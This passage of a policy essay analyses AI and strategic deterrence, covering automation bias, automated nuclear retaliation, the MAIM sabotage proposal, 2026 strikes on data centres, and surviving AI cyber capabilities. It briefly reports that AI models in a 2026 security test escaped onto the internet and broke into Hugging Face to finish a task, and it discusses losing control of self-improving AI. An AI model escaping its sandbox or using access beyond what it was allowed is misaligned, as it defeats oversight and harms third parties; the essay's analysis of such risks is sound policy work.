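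An attacker could not remove this doubt by rehearsing. A navy can check whether it is following a particular submarine, but no country can practise destroying every enemy submarine, missile truck and silo at once while the enemy tries to stop it. Even 300 successful tracking exercises, about the number Fetter's arithmetic would require, would not test the attacker against tricks the defender was saving for a war.

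Leaders may trust the system anyway. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's judgement when one's own would be better. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored a system, some with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events it failed to point out, and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely reliable information. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* adds that AI systems are well known for sounding confident when they are wrong, and SIPRI (2025) warns that opaque advice from a machine can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

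Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about the right amount as they gain experience. Nobody can gain that experience with disarming strikes. Leaders might trust an AI system about submarines because they have found it usually right about tanks and aircraft.

Winter-Levy thinks leaders would hold back even if they believed a first strike could succeed, and notes that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when it alone had nuclear weapons. This is somewhat reassuring, but an AI system's estimate of a 99.9 per cent chance of success would have strengthened the case of the American officers who recommended a first strike in 1961. If such an estimate were wrong, the victim's surviving weapons could still destroy the attacker's cities, even though they had failed to deter the attack.

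### How a worried defender might respond

A government may start to doubt that its weapons would survive an attack long before anyone can destroy them. A 2018 RAND report, described in Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, warned that a country whose rival was getting better at finding its missiles might build more of them or even consider striking first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect nuclear powers in this position to move towards hair-trigger alert and to take more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. Schelling described this spiral of increasingly sensitive warning systems.

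The defender could also let local commanders fire without orders from the capital. In the earlier example with twenty missiles, this would restore the 18 per cent chance of retaliation after an attack on the command system, but it would make a mistaken launch more likely.

Or the defender could give some of this authority to a machine. Horowitz argues that the less confident a state is in its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might find automation tempting. Autocrats might also prefer a machine to officers who could disobey them. He admits there is hardly any evidence yet. Russia, his main example, fits the argument awkwardly because it has shown the most interest in nuclear weapons without crews despite having thousands of warheads. Horowitz attributes this interest to Russia's conventional forces being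 weaker than America's.

Automating retaliation could make the threat of it more believable, because the attacker could no longer hope that the victim would decide against pointless revenge. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cites experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. But human control has been valuable. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be a false alarm. An automated system with the power to launch might have acted on it.

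The United States, Britain, France and China have said they will not hand key nuclear decisions to AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) questions whether such assurances settle the matter for every nuclear power. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* is more optimistic that governments will keep AI out of launch decisions, but expects AI to make war more likely through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of events.

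The time available to decide also matters. The commander of a hidden British submarine can take time to find out whether the country has been destroyed, but a government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes cannot wait. This makes automation more attractive and a false alarm more dangerous. Horowitz would like nuclear states to agree to keep humans in control of launches, but he expects the states least sure that their weapons would survive to be the least willing to sign.

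## Could the chance of sabotage deter a race to superintelligence?

If a country fears that a rival's AI could one day find its nuclear weapons, it could try to stop the rival from building that AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect the great powers to do this, and they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

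They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it might be able to disarm its nuclear rivals or invent weapons nobody has thought of, while a state that lost control of it could endanger everyone. Other powers would see both outcomes as threats to their survival and would disable the project before it succeeded. A government that understands this should expect its bid to fail, and so not make one.

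### What a saboteur would do

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

1. Spies and hackers find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers covertly damage the project. They might corrupt the training data, make chips fail more often, or steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres, their cooling systems or the power plants that supply them.
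4. Missiles or bombs hit the data centres or power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres at once, or to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and doubt that a state could protect a large project. Nothing can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. A data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long to build, would be hard to cool and enlarge, and could push the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also attack it during construction.

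MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but it works differently. A nuclear power threatens to hit back after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM acts before the rival has harmed it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The paper calls it pre-emption, though it is closer to what strategists call prevention, since the rival may be years from attacking anybody.

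Nuclear retaliation deters by punishment, while the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder deter by what strategists call denial, the threat to make an action fail. Bundy's argument was plausible because nuclear retaliation would be a disaster beyond history. Losing a data centre would be expensive, but no leader would consider it a disaster on that scale.

### How likely would sabotage have to be?

The break-even probability can be calculated for a race as it was for a first strike, with sabotage in place of retaliation. Suppose a state gains 50 if it wins the race and loses 5 if it is sabotaged, mostly in wasted chips and electricity. If the state loses nothing by holding back, sabotage deters it only when the probability of sabotage is above the break-even value of 50/55, or 91 per cent.

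If a state loses 10 by holding back, perhaps because a rival may build superintelligence first, the formula gives a break-even probability of 60/55. This is more than 1, so no probability of sabotage is high enough to deter the state. The result assumes that a sabotaged state does not also fall behind its rival. If it does, it loses 15 when it is stopped, and the break-even probability is 92 per cent.

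Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a simpler objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They pointed out that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having a rival wreck it. If the two losses are equal, the break-even probability of sabotage is 100 per cent, so the state may as well continue.

The threat deters much more strongly if sabotage could start a war in which the racing state would lose 1,000. A 5 per cent chance of that war is then enough to deter a state that loses nothing by holding back, and about 6 per cent is enough if it loses 10 by holding back. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of sabotage, and one act of sabotage in ten leads to war. Racing is then worth −27 on average, compared with 22.5 without the risk of war. Almost all of the deterrence comes from the fear of war, which MAIM does not officially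 threaten.

But the saboteur would suffer from the war too. If it expects to lose 60 by letting its rival win and 1,000 in a war, it should attack only if the chance of war is below 6 per cent. At 5 per cent, the threat is still credible, and it deters a racer who thinks sabotage is at least 48 per cent likely and loses nothing by holding back. So some threats are both credible and frightening enough to deter, but only by a narrow margin. If an attack had only an even chance of stopping the project, the saboteur could accept no more than a 3 per cent risk of war.

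This creates a problem for the proposals meant to keep MAIM safe. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centres far from cities and agree on the steps of escalation, so that sabotage does not turn into war. These are good ideas, but the better they work, the further the loss from being caught falls towards 5, and the more the threat depends on sabotage being almost certain to succeed.

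### Where is the red line?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of advanced AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis judges MAIM against seven conditions drawn from the literature on deterrence. Three concern the red line, the step that triggers a response. A rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the deterrer must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly. The deterrer must also be able and willing to carry out its threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival must care about what it stands to gain and lose.

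Abecassis thinks the red line is the main weakness. Hendrycks suggested drawing it at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human help. By then a rival might have very little time to act. AI also takes over research gradually, so there may be no particular day when an attack looks justified. A model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too, whatever its developers intended.

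This gradual approach is already visible. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* described AI coding agents as crucial to AI engineering and suggested that such a feedback loop may be in its early stages. Nobody has publicly treated this as a reason to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the U.S. power grid.

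The example shows that a vague threat can deter when the punishment is terrible, but MAIM's lower rungs are not terrible. A blackout is also sudden, and everybody notices it. Schelling's warning fits AI better. He thought that keeping an enemy guessing was least effective against a rival who advances in moderate steps.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres. Both are easier to see. But countries would then have to delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, which MAIM was supposed to let them keep.

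### Stopping a project or slowing it

Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they may notice sabotage, return to an earlier saved version and carry on. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. Abecassis adds that in the war games he knows of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both kept going, but more slowly, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

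The result depends heavily on whether sabotage would only delay the state. Suppose sabotage is certain, but the state has a one-in-ten chance of recovering and winning. That chance is worth 5, which equals the loss from the sabotage. If the chance is any higher, the state should race even though it knows it will be sabotaged, unless it also fears a war.

Physical attacks could do more lasting damage, but *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by one of MAIM's earlier critics at RAND, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think fewer targets matter. The most advanced models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in enormous buildings that give off a lot of heat, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

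The disagreement is partly about whether a project can move to other sites. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of disabling each of ten sites, and any one of them could finish the work alone, the chance of stopping the project is only 35 per cent. If the project needs all ten sites, the attacker is almost certain to stop it. Training that can spread over many places, or needs much less computing power, would therefore weaken MAIM considerably.

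Hendrycks and Khoja also say that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence, because sabotage would slow a determined rival, force it to spend money on protection, and show that others were prepared to go further. Those effects may justify sabotage, but a rival that keeps racing at a slower pace has not been deterred.

### What would stop the saboteur?

Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons will very probably survive and reach their targets. These weapons do not start wars by themselves, and both sides understand all this. By contrast, a state may not notice a rival's AI project or know how dangerous it is, and its attempt to stop the project may fail.

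Wildeford and Delaney set a much stricter standard than Waltz did, but he was talking about the loss of cities. When the threatened loss is a data centre, deterrence does require the high probabilities they ask for.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are judging MAIM by the rules for retaliation. A saboteur acts first, so it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. The target also does not need to know who sabotaged it, because the prospect of failure is discouraging no matter who causes the failure.

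They are right that MAIM does not need a second-strike force. Their point about anonymity is harder to accept, because they also want early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and a warning works only if the rival recognises it as one. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which gives hackers cover, but the same unpredictability may lead a developer to mistake a warning for a bug.

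The more serious objection is that the threat of retaliation may deter the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use essentially the same threat to show that vague red lines work. If it has kept China and Russia from attacking the American power grid, it may also keep them from attacking the power supply of an American data centre.

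This should especially trouble believers in existential deterrence. If even a slight risk of nuclear retaliation stops any leader from attacking a nuclear power, it should also stop a leader from bombing that power's data centres. MAIM requires leaders to fear that sabotage will lead to nuclear war when they consider racing, but not when they consider sabotage.

The two sides may not care equally about the outcome, which would resolve this problem. A state that expects to lose its independence has more to fear from waiting than its rival has from stopping. As in the Cuban missile crisis, the state with more at stake can accept a higher risk of war.

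### Telling dangerous projects from harmless ones

A saboteur has to know what to attack and when. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives four reasons why knowing this may be difficult.

Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but they do not reliably show how close a country is to superintelligence. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. Better algorithms can produce progress that satellite images do not show. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. It may happen in many places, since at least a dozen American laboratories were working on the most advanced models when Arnold wrote. Spying can itself raise tensions, because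 a spy who can check a rival's progress can also steal its discoveries.

Even a good intelligence agency would raise many false alarms. Suppose a country has twenty large AI projects, one of which is a bid for superintelligence. A rival's analysts have a 90 per cent chance of recognising it, and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others. On average, they will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two alarms in three will be false.

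Mistakes like these cause pointless attacks and also weaken deterrence. A state has less reason to hold back if its rival is likely to attack an ordinary cloud-computing project by mistake, because holding back then does less to keep it safe. Both sides may also reason like Schelling's householder and burglar. Arnold imagines each government expecting the other to attack if it suspects a breakthrough, and so deciding to attack first.

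Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They propose inspections, and the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand them. In one speculative version, AI inspectors would read a developer's code on site and report only whether the developer was breaking the rules, without revealing any secrets.

MIRI finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten a project it can't identify, and it may need inspections to identify it. The state could threaten something else, such as a plainly harmless project, but doing so looks like blackmail. Arms-control agreements show that rivals sometimes accept inspections for their own reasons. If they did so here, MAIM would be easier to operate and less necessary.

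### The risk of preventive war

MAIM assumes that leaders will understand what superintelligence could do and act on that understanding. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines when such an understanding would lead to war. It considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can match or exceed human abilities.

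The newsletter Import AI quotes the main finding of the published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. A preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. The risk rises further if they expect the change to be rapid and whoever gets there first to stay ahead. MAIM works only if leaders hold these same beliefs, since a government that doesn't take superintelligence seriously will not threaten anyone over it. But a government that takes it seriously enough to threaten an attack may decide to attack without threatening first.

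Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the beliefs are dangerous anyway, and that MAIM gives leaders a less drastic option. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it had no hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. That is plausible, and it makes MAIM a way to limit a conflict, provided leaders start with the mildest measures and do not escalate.

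History gives some reason to doubt that rival states would act at all. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American interest in crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States held back even though China had no bomb yet. A strike on American or Chinese data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless, but that this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

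### When winning might also be a disaster

Hendrycks and Khoja think success could be a catastrophe for the winner, because humans would have little oversight of AIs that were designing their own successors. The calculation so far has left out this risk. If an undisturbed project has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a loss of control valued at −1,000, the project is worth −2.5 on average, and the state should not pursue it even if nobody threatens sabotage. With a 1 per cent chance, the project is still worth 39.5 on average, and the probability of sabotage needed to deter the state falls only from 91 to 89 per cent.

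The danger could also increase the number of potential saboteurs because, as Hendrycks and Khoja point out, a country's allies would be at risk too. If four states each had an independent 50 per cent chance of sabotaging the project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 94 per cent, just above the level needed to deter a state that loses nothing by waiting.

This is the part of the MAIM argument that most resembles Bundy's. Leaders fear what might follow once nobody is in control, whatever forces the rival has. But Bundy's leaders could avoid the danger by not starting a war, whereas a leader who gives up superintelligence is still in danger if somebody else builds it. If a rival would otherwise run the same 5 per cent risk, holding back carries an expected loss of at least 50, and racing looks better again, at least to a leader who thinks his own project would replace the rival's.

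*Against racing to AGI* sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose fear of losing control lowers the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 2. A state that trusts its rival to hold back will now hold back too, but one that expects its rival to race will still race, to get 2 rather than 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a state can influence its opponent's choice and should rarely be certain that the opponent will race.

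The risk of losing control does most to deter a race when leaders believe in it and trust each other a little. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that leaders would accept a risk above 10 per cent rather than let a rival win. By contrast, when scientists on the Manhattan Project worried that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the limit for acceptable risk at three in a million.

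### Data centres under attack in 2026

Wildeford and Delaney wrote that most people considered firing missiles at data centres unacceptable. Then, in 2026, several armies carried out similar attacks. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) describes the attacks in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine as a new front in war.

The first came in early March, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near one in Bahrain. The strikes damaged buildings and power supplies, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that around 60 AWS services went down in the region. The Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites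 a Reuters report that this was the first known case of military action disrupting a big American technology company's data centre.

The disruption stayed local, whereas earlier software faults at AWS had caused outages around the world (Chan, 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones, so that the other zones can take over if one fails. It told customers to move their work elsewhere.

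The local damage lasted much longer. A second zone in Bahrain failed in April, which took the whole region offline. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reports that in July Iran claimed to have hit the hub with cruise missiles. In September, AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or in one of its three Emirati zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that most customers had already moved.

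Data centres then became targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, and disrupted services, according to *Drone Strikes Hit Three Yandex Data Centers, Disrupting Digital Services* (Ofonagoro, 2026). One was the 63-megawatt Kaluga campus, the largest data centre in Russia. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that the second attack in two days knocked parts of it offline. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres. On 19 October, a Russian ballistic missile destroyed a data centre belonging to the telecoms company Datagroup, and it cannot reopen, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike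 destroys major telecom data center* (2026).

These attacks support one of Hendrycks and colleagues' points, that data centres are large and hard to hide, and that a drone can put one out of action for months. Russia's nuclear weapons did not deter Ukraine, just as they had not in Kursk in 2024.

They are weaker evidence that sabotage could stop an AI project. Cloud customers could move because AWS had spare computers elsewhere, and a developer with several large sites might do the same. Moving would be much harder for a project that needed most of its computing power in one place.

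The attacks also did not test MAIM. The countries involved were already at war, and none of them is known to have been trying to stop a rival from building superintelligence. The attacks therefore don't show whether China would bomb a data centre in Texas in peacetime. They may have discouraged some investment, though. Six months after the first strikes, OpenAI had still not signed a lease at a huge data-centre complex planned for Abu Dhabi, according to MSN's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), but the report does not establish that the strikes were the reason.

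### What governments have said

No government appears to have publicly adopted or formally rejected MAIM. A government secretly sabotaging its rivals would not announce it, but sabotage does little to deter a rival that does not know about it.

American policy suggests that MAIM is not deterring the United States. The government's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that expected China to wreck its most advanced projects would have less reason to talk like this. The same paper says that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. If so, China's restraint is a success for MAIM only if it comes from fear of American sabotage, and there is no public evidence that it does.

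Researchers at RAND have been looking for alternatives. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race as a series of games and finds that adding catastrophic risks such as misuse and misalignment to the games could create conditions for cooperation. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster, regardless of who is ahead, by making its AI infrastructure more resilient and preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. This is nearly the opposite of MAIM, which works only if both sides leave their projects easy to sabotage.

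## Could a hidden or surviving AI capability deter an attack?

Bombing a rival's data centres might stop it from training a new model, but copies of its existing models could survive elsewhere. A state able to disable a rival's AI programme might still be deterred if it could not know what would be left, or what the rival might do with it, just as Waltz thought doubt about a few hidden warheads would deter an attack.

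The most relevant published arguments are about secret weapons and hacking. Applying them to a surviving AI capability is mostly inference, and the probabilities used here are illustrations, not estimates.

### What might be left

Model weights are computer files, so a state can copy them and hide the copies in army bases, embassies or a friendly country. If it hides twenty copies and the attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying each, the chance that at least one survives is 88 per cent. With fifty copies it is 99.5 per cent. A state could also hide copies of a model it had stolen. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

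Openly released models are the hardest to eliminate, because anyone may have downloaded them. But the attacker has them too, so it can study their capabilities and prepare for them. Unreleased models are more worrying. A security specialist quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* points out that China has models that are not publicly available. The real gap between China and the United States could therefore be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest.

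Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, so a state that had lost its largest data centres might still run its models on smaller ones, or on computers it had secretly rented abroad. Its engineers could also rebuild the programme, but that might take years.

The state might also have access to the attacker's own networks. In the joint advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, CISA and other American agencies concluded that Volt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, was preparing for disruptive attacks in a crisis. An American strike on Chinese data centres would not remove this access, because the compromised systems are in the United States.

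The access is also hard to remove by other means. In *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network*, Kapko (2026) reports findings from the security team Black Lotus Labs. After American authorities disrupted one of Volt Typhoon's networks in early 2024, the hackers relied more on short-lived chains of hijacked routers and other devices, and could build a new chain in less than two minutes. The team notified hundreds of victims but warned that its count was incomplete.

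American authorities have had some successes against China-backed hacking. In August 2026, they disrupted a campaign that had lasted for years (Jones, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*, 2026). But Ferren, Segal and Doshi judge in *The Cyber Gap* (2026) that such disruptions have not meaningfully reduced China's overall capacity.

Volt Typhoon shows the kind of network access that a surviving AI could use. It is not an example of a surviving AI capability, since hackers were breaking into networks long before AI could help them much.

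### Adapting Wohlstetter's hurdles

A copy of the weights on a hard drive cannot retaliate against anyone. Wohlstetter's six hurdles for a nuclear force, from his RAND essay, can be adapted to an AI capability:

1. In peacetime, the state must keep the AI ready for use without letting spies steal it or causing an accident.
2. At least one usable copy of the weights must survive the attack.
3. The state must still have enough computing power and electricity to run it.
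4. Somebody must decide to retaliate, and the order must get through.
5. The AI or its operators must be able to get into networks that matter to the attacker.
6. The damage must be serious in spite of backups, manual controls and repairs.

Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a copy survives, a 30 per cent chance that the state can run it, a 30 per cent chance that it has access to important networks, and a 50 per cent chance that the government decides to retaliate. If these are independent, the chance of retaliation is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5, or about 4 per cent.

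Making more copies of the AI would hardly help. Even if a copy were certain to survive, the chance of retaliation would rise only to 4.5 per cent, whereas doubling the chance of having enough computing power would raise it to 8 per cent. A government that wants its AI to deter an attack should therefore focus more on hiding chips and generators than copies.

The decision to retaliate is especially hard to predict. On a Lawfare podcast, the analyst Dakota Cary said it is really hard to tell at what point in a conflict China would attack civilian infrastructure in the United States. A government that has lost its data centres could also put its cities at risk if it retaliated by causing blackouts in a nuclear-armed country.

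A state could let an AI decide whether to retaliate, which might make the threat more credible, as it might with nuclear weapons. But Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that a state must also reassure its rival that holding back will keep the rival safe. This is harder if an AI makes the decision and nobody can easily overrule it.

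According to CSIS's *Red Kraken*, in July 2026 OpenAI models undergoing a security test found a way onto the internet and broke into the AI website Hugging Face to complete their task. An AI that can do this may be good at clearing the fifth hurdle, but a government might hesitate to keep it ready for years, for fear that it would fail at the first.

### How bad would the reprisal be?

In the earlier example, a leader counted a clean victory as a gain of 1 and retaliation as a loss of 100, and had nothing to lose by waiting. A 4 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation would be enough to deter that leader. A 4 per cent chance of reprisal by AI would be enough only if the reprisal meant a loss of at least about 24. If the loss were 5, the chance of reprisal would have to be about 17 per cent.

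Cyberattacks in 2026 caused much less damage than a nuclear explosion would. In *Changing China's Cyber Calculus*, Ferren and Segal (2026) describe several attacks they attribute to hackers linked to Iran. In July at least twelve American states reported attacks on water utilities, some of which lost water pressure. In August a British newspaper reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a power plant for four days.

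These attacks came after the United States and Israel had attacked Iran, so Iran had a strong motive to do as much harm as it could. But it may have held back for fear of the response, and Ferren and Segal warn that the attacks do not show the full extent of the threat to American infrastructure. China may have much better access.

AI could make a reprisal more damaging. Ferren and colleagues say that AI tools can now find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, though the same tools can also make software safer on a large scale. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* cites a British government assessment that AI's cyber capabilities are doubling every four months.

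At that rate they would grow eightfold in a year. This is a problem for a state that relies on a surviving copy, because the copy may hardly improve after the attack while the attacker's models keep getting better. A year later, a copy that had matched the attacker's best model would be about an eighth as capable by that measure. The attacker could use its newer models to find and fix the flaws that the copy could exploit.

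But a flaw may go unrepaired after it is found. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* calls for every business that uses software to strengthen its defences within months, but Cary doubts that some of Volt Typhoon's victims could keep out a determined military even within the next decade. An old model might therefore still work against a neglected water utility long after it had become useless against a bank.

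The attacker may also fear something much worse than a blackout, since nobody knows what a very advanced AI might do. Suppose there is a 98 per cent chance that a reprisal would do 5 units of harm and a 2 per cent chance that it would do 1,000. The average harm is about 25 units, just enough for a 4 per cent chance of reprisal to deter a leader who loses nothing by waiting. Four-fifths of that average comes from the small chance of catastrophe. This reasoning resembles Bundy's argument that leaders fear what they cannot predict, but it requires a leader to take seriously an overall chance of catastrophe of less than one in a thousand. Soviet officials in 1969 apparently did not worry about considerably larger risks.

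### Revealing a secret without losing it

A capability can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, illustrate this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country, but has not told the Americans. A government can announce that it has a secret capability, but its rival may not believe the claim. If the government demonstrates the capability, the rival may find a way to counter it.

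In the 1960s, the United States kept its success in tracking Soviet submarines secret. A spy ring revealed it, and the Americans needed years to recover some of what they had lost. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to interfere with Soviet military communications. Green and Long think the United States concealed the programme because the Soviet Union could have corrected the weaknesses fairly easily.

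By contrast, after a Soviet aircraft shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it could listen to Soviet air-defence radio. Changing the radio procedures would have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air-defence forces were likely to resist a major overhaul. In a later article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long conclude that states are more likely to reveal a capability if others could duplicate it and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

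By this standard, a state could safely reveal that it has hidden copies of its model weights, because a rival still would not know where they were. Access to foreign networks is the more important part of the threat, but revealing which networks the state can enter would be much riskier, because the rival could then lock it out.

Demonstrating a hidden capability strengthens the threat of reprisal much more when the flaws it exploits are hard to repair. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the capability exists and a 20 per cent chance that it would work if it did. The attacker then puts the chance of a successful reprisal at 4 per cent. A demonstration convinces the attacker that the capability exists. If the attacker's repairs then reduce the chance that it works to 5 per cent, the threat is hardly stronger than before. If the flaws are hard to repair and the chance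 falls only to 15 per cent, the threat is almost four times as strong.

Green and Long suggest using deception to reveal what a weapon can do while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft were effective while feeding it misleading information about the technology. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, agrees that a state can reveal a capability without revealing its technical details. He adds that a weapon kept completely secret may fail in war if nobody has practised with it in realistic conditions.

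A government could let its rival watch an AI break into a replica of a power company's network, without revealing any flaws it had found in the rival's real networks. This would be more convincing than an announcement, but it would also give the rival a reason to inspect all its systems again with its own AI.

China may already have tried something similar with cyber intrusions. Schneier, in *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials at a secret meeting in December 2024 linked years of intrusions into American infrastructure to American support for Taiwan. Their remarks were indirect, but most of the Americans present understood them as an admission. According to SecurityWeek, American officials concluded that the attacks were meant to scare the United States away from a conflict over Taiwan.

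China apparently did not lose all its access by hinting at it, since Black Lotus Labs was still describing Volt Typhoon's operations in October 2026. The Americans also do not know how much access China has. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* says that the United States and its allies do not know with confidence which of their systems China could attack. Stanford FSI's *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* says that officials will almost certainly never know the full scope of Salt Typhoon, a separate Chinese campaign against telephone companies.

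So the second premise of existential deterrence, that no attacker can rule out retaliation, may hold better for hacking than it did for China's missiles in 1969. But an attacker can be unsure what a rival can do without being deterred by it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy Fundamentally Misunderstands China’s Threat* warns that Chinese access could constrain American decisions in a future confrontation, but there is no public evidence yet that it has done so.

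### Speed and attribution

An AI reprisal could be as fast as a missile if the state already had access to the right networks, but gaining new access might take months. Meanwhile, the attacker could repair its systems and look for the surviving computers. If the delay reduced the chance of having access from 30 to 10 per cent, the overall chance of a reprisal would fall from 4 to 1.4 per cent.

The victim must also know whom to punish, which is harder after covert sabotage than after a missile strike. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. If the attacker thinks the victim has only a 50 per cent chance of identifying it, the 4 per cent chance of a reprisal falls to 2 per cent.

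These difficulties may partly explain why cyber deterrence has a poor record. Ferren and colleagues judge that American efforts to deter Chinese cyberattacks have not changed China's behaviour. Lonergan, however, writes that great powers have struggled to deter malicious hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks in particular circumstances. She expects the same to be true of AI.

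A state might therefore be able to deter an unmistakable attack, such as a missile strike on its data centres, but not a long series of small acts of sabotage. This is the same problem as with MAIM's red lines, except that here the owner of the AI project has to draw them.

### What does the attacker lose by waiting?

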